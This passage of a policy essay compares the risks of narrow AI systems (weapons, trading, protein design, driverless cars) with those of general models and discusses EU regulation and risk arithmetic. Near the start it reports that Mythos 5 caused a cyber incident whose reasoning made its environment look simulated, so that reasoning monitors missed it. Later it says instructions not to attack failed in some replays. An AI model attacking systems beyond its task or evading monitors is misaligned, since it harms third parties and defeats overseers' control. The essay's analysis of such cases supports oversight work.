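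Such reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that supervise a model. Monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning made the surroundings look simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviours reliably. Narrow systems don't pose this problem. The code in the Russian drones, for example, simply listed the objects they were meant to attack.

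In another respect, the general models behaved much like narrow ones. They pursued one task and disregarded its side effects, as did the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what had happened.

### If general AI stopped improving today

The claim that the danger of narrow AI does not depend on superintelligence is easy to defend literally, since people have already died and nobody has built a superintelligence. How much of the danger depends on ordinary general models is harder to say. Imagining that those models stopped improving today helps separate the danger that depends on them from the danger that does not.

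Trading and missile warning would hardly change, because the flash crash, the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Patriot shootdowns all happened before large language models existed. Driverless cars would keep their current faults until their makers fixed them, as Waymo has been trying to do with mixed success.

After a halt, attack drones would remain and probably keep spreading. Russia's drones run on a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The general models that can already write guidance code would also still exist, and people who have downloaded Kimi K3 could use it indefinitely. A halt would mainly prevent a future in which someone with no engineering skill could ask a model for a finished weapon.

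Targeting software would also remain available after a halt, since Lavender was already in use by 2023. States with too few analysts to read all the messages they intercept could still use today's models to do it.

Of these cases, the risk in biology depends most on how general AI develops. If that development were halted, the open design tools would stay online, and their developers could still improve them with new laboratory data. But much of the expected increase in danger comes from agents that operate these tools for people who couldn't do so themselves, and those agents would stay at their present level. Nobody has measured how much a design tool helps an attacker without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much risk would remain.

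Some risk would therefore remain in all six cases, though it would grow more slowly in biology and drone building. This supports the claim as worded. But a halt today would leave very capable general models in place, so the exercise is weak evidence about a world that never had them.

### Arguments about priority

The simplest argument for putting narrow AI first is that it has already harmed people. Investigators can examine wreckage, trading records and crash reports, and propose repairs that engineers know how to make. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related argument about military AI. They call its "existential risks" "very real and present", in contrast to fears about future systems, which they consider speculative. Many of the systems that worry them are general models, so they are arguing for attention to present uses of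 AI, whether narrow or general.

But past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In early 1945 nuclear weapons had killed nobody, and that was no reason to ignore them. The cyber incidents also make it harder to dismiss the dangers of general AI as speculation.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sees narrow AI as part of the solution. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He recommends building powerful tools that lack at least one of these, and proposes limits on computing power to prevent systems that have all three. A protein model that can't send email or create fake accounts can't do what Mythos 5 did. Waymo's safety record shows how much good a specialised system can do.

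This argument is strong on loss of control but weaker on misuse, because a poisoner needs a tool that reliably does what its user wants. Aguirre's institute also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so his position doesn't imply that every narrow tool is safe. It does suggest that policymakers could make misuse worse by solving the problem of loss of control. Restricting general models and encouraging specialised ones without any checks might lead to more open biological tools.

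In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) find it hard to construct a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, by which they mean serious damage to human well-being worldwide. But they think the spread of these weapons would make such a catastrophe more likely.

Automated border patrols could accidentally start firing at each other, and the clash could escalate into a war. A system that predicts conflicts could wrongly warn of an imminent attack. Even if people still made the decisions, automation could leave them with more information to take in and less time to decide.

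In another scenario, AI could become good at finding nuclear launchers that are now safely hidden. A country that feared losing its missiles might then fire them early in a crisis. The software would be doing its task perfectly, with no representation of the fear it caused. This is the most serious way a narrow system's competence could contribute to a catastrophe, and accuracy testing would not reveal the problem.

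Clarke and Whittlestone also expect that successful rules on autonomous weapons would be good practice for governing more advanced AI. The Geneva talks offer some support for this, since states have had to argue about definitions, verification and human control. But twelve years of talks have produced no binding rule, and they have also given states a chance to learn how to obstruct rules on general AI.

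The falling cost of training weakens any sharp ranking of narrow and general AI by risk. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes how cheaper training lets more people afford any given capability, while the richest developers use the savings to reach new ones. Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few leading companies and spread later. Image recognition has already gone through this. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the cost of training a classifier to a standard level of accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

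If this pattern holds, risks that now come from general AI at a few companies will later become proliferation risks. The delay gives governments time to prepare, for example by improving DNA screening before more people can design hazardous proteins. The delay helps less with attack drones, because the relevant software is already cheap.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that either kind of AI calls for exceptional measures. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argued that new abilities change the world slowly, because people and institutions take decades to adopt them, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They preferred to make society more resilient rather than try to stop proliferation, because they thought that trying to stop it would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure.

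Driverless cars fit this picture well, with their permits, restricted areas and gradual expansion. The cyber incidents partly fit it too. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which is an ordinary security measure.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people adopt general models quickly even in fields such as medicine and law, often without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their analysis excluded military AI, and this gap matters more for narrow weapons. An army at war has strong reasons to skip the caution that slows civilian adoption, as both sides in Ukraine have shown.

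### How much risk is acceptable

Comparing risks requires an agreed way to measure them, which engineers have had for decades. Khlaaf and Myers West trace it to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr recommended that the risk from nuclear power be no greater than the everyday risks people normally accept, about one death per 10,000 people a year. He held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

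Engineers turn such a limit into a requirement for each safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. One common scale has four levels. The function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and 0.001% to 0.01% of those times at the highest.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of replacing this tradition with something much looser. The companies' safety frameworks contain goals such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", but give no acceptable probability and don't define the terms. The companies also borrow the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation authorities certify specific aircraft designs and have no test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, Khlaaf and Myers West think tests of a model's general abilities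 do little to prove that it is fit for war.

AISI's replays show what a numerical standard would mean in practice. The note telling Mythos 5 not to attack failed in 12% of samples. If the note were a safety function, that failure rate would be too high for even the lowest level. The comparison is rough because there were only 25 samples, the note was in a progress summary instead of the main instructions, and the model's usual safeguards were off. Still, it gives people a specific number to debate, unlike a promise to avoid catastrophe.

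The charge is fair about the missing numbers, but without them it is harder to show that the companies' thresholds are looser. The companies can also reasonably reply that engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because they have observed thousands of valves, whereas nobody has comparable data on how often a model would help someone start an epidemic. Attackers also adapt to safeguards, so even a carefully measured failure rate may not last, and a precise figure could give false confidence.

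Narrow systems are easier to assess in this way because they have a defined task. A regulator can require that a car enter a closed lane no more than once in a set number of miles, then count the violations. But established military practice has not always met the standard that Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve. The American army knew from tests that Patriot misclassified targets, and used it in war anyway. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise a tool used in Gaza that estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. In both cases, a requirement to state the error rate would have helped only if a commander had then refused to use the system.

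They also reject average human performance as a benchmark for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This makes sense for a warning system, where one unusual failure could start a war. It is less convincing for driverless cars, because human drivers are the realistic alternative and comparing the two has produced some of the best evidence on any narrow system.

### Rules by use and rules by capability

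The European Union's AI Act uses both main approaches to regulation. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026. The risk depends mostly on how a system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or helping to run critical infrastructure.

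Regulating by use suits narrow AI because the same small recognition network may be harmless on a farm and deadly on a drone. But this approach depends on someone declaring the use, and a developer who publishes a vision program may not know who will adapt it. Regulating by capability covers a powerful model before anyone has chosen what to do with it, but it usually relies on thresholds of computing power, which small specialised models fall below.

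Delays have left the law more focused on general models for now. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. After an amendment in 2026, the rules for most high-risk uses will apply only from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. One reason for the delays is that the European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. The first of these standards came out in October 2026.

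More importantly, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the law's drafters considered international law a better framework for weapons. The Act does cover systems with both military and civilian uses, so a company can't avoid the rules just by also selling to an army.

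This exclusion removes attack drones, targeting software and missile defence from the Act. Together, these systems account for most of the deaths in the six cases. The Act also largely doesn't apply to the other three kinds of system, for different reasons. Vehicle law covers most of what driverless cars must do, trading algorithms come under financial rules, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A protein model that isn't exempt is usually too specialised to count as general-purpose and has no use that the Act lists as high-risk.

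The EU AI Act bans police from using AI to predict, from profiling alone, whether a person will commit a crime, but it would not stop an army from using similar software to decide whom to bomb. The army would still have to obey humanitarian law, though that law sets no standard for the software's accuracy.

Governments could close the gap without bringing weapons under a consumer safety law. They could apply the same two approaches through military procurement, by limiting where an army may use a system and testing what it can do. For biological models, a rule based on measured abilities would work better than one based on declared use or computing power, but it would require regular measurement, which no one is doing.

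### Why rankings are fragile

Policymakers with a limited budget may still want to know which risk is larger. A common method is to estimate the average number of deaths a year. For a narrow weapon that many people hold, this is

deaths a year = holders × uses per holder × share of uses that go wrong × deaths per failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 holders each use the weapon 10 times a year, 0.1% of uses go wrong, and each failure kills three people. That makes 300 deaths a year. If a catastrophe caused by general AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, the average is 1,000 deaths a year.

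| Assumption | Narrow weapon | General AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 300 | 1,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Narrow weapon has 100,000 holders | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The order reverses when the chance of catastrophe falls below about 1 in 33,000, but nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000 in a case like this. It would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance was probably below 1 in 10,000, by the statistics used to test missile warning systems. The number of holders is also uncertain, and if the software can be downloaded, that number could grow tenfold before anyone counted.

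The two columns are not independent either. If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, the spread of narrow weapons makes a wider war more likely. If it adds a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of a war that kills 10 million people, the narrow total would rise from 300 to 400, and a quarter of it would come from an event that accident statistics don't include.

An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Spread over the world's population, 300 deaths a year amount to about one in 27 million people, a risk most people would ignore. If all the deaths occurred in one city of a million, residents would face a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000, three times the limit Starr recommended for nuclear power. With the general AI catastrophe, there would be no deaths in nearly every year, and then a disaster from which some countries might never recover. Starr measured the danger to an individual and the danger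 of a single event with many deaths on separate scales, and thought a democracy had to weigh both.
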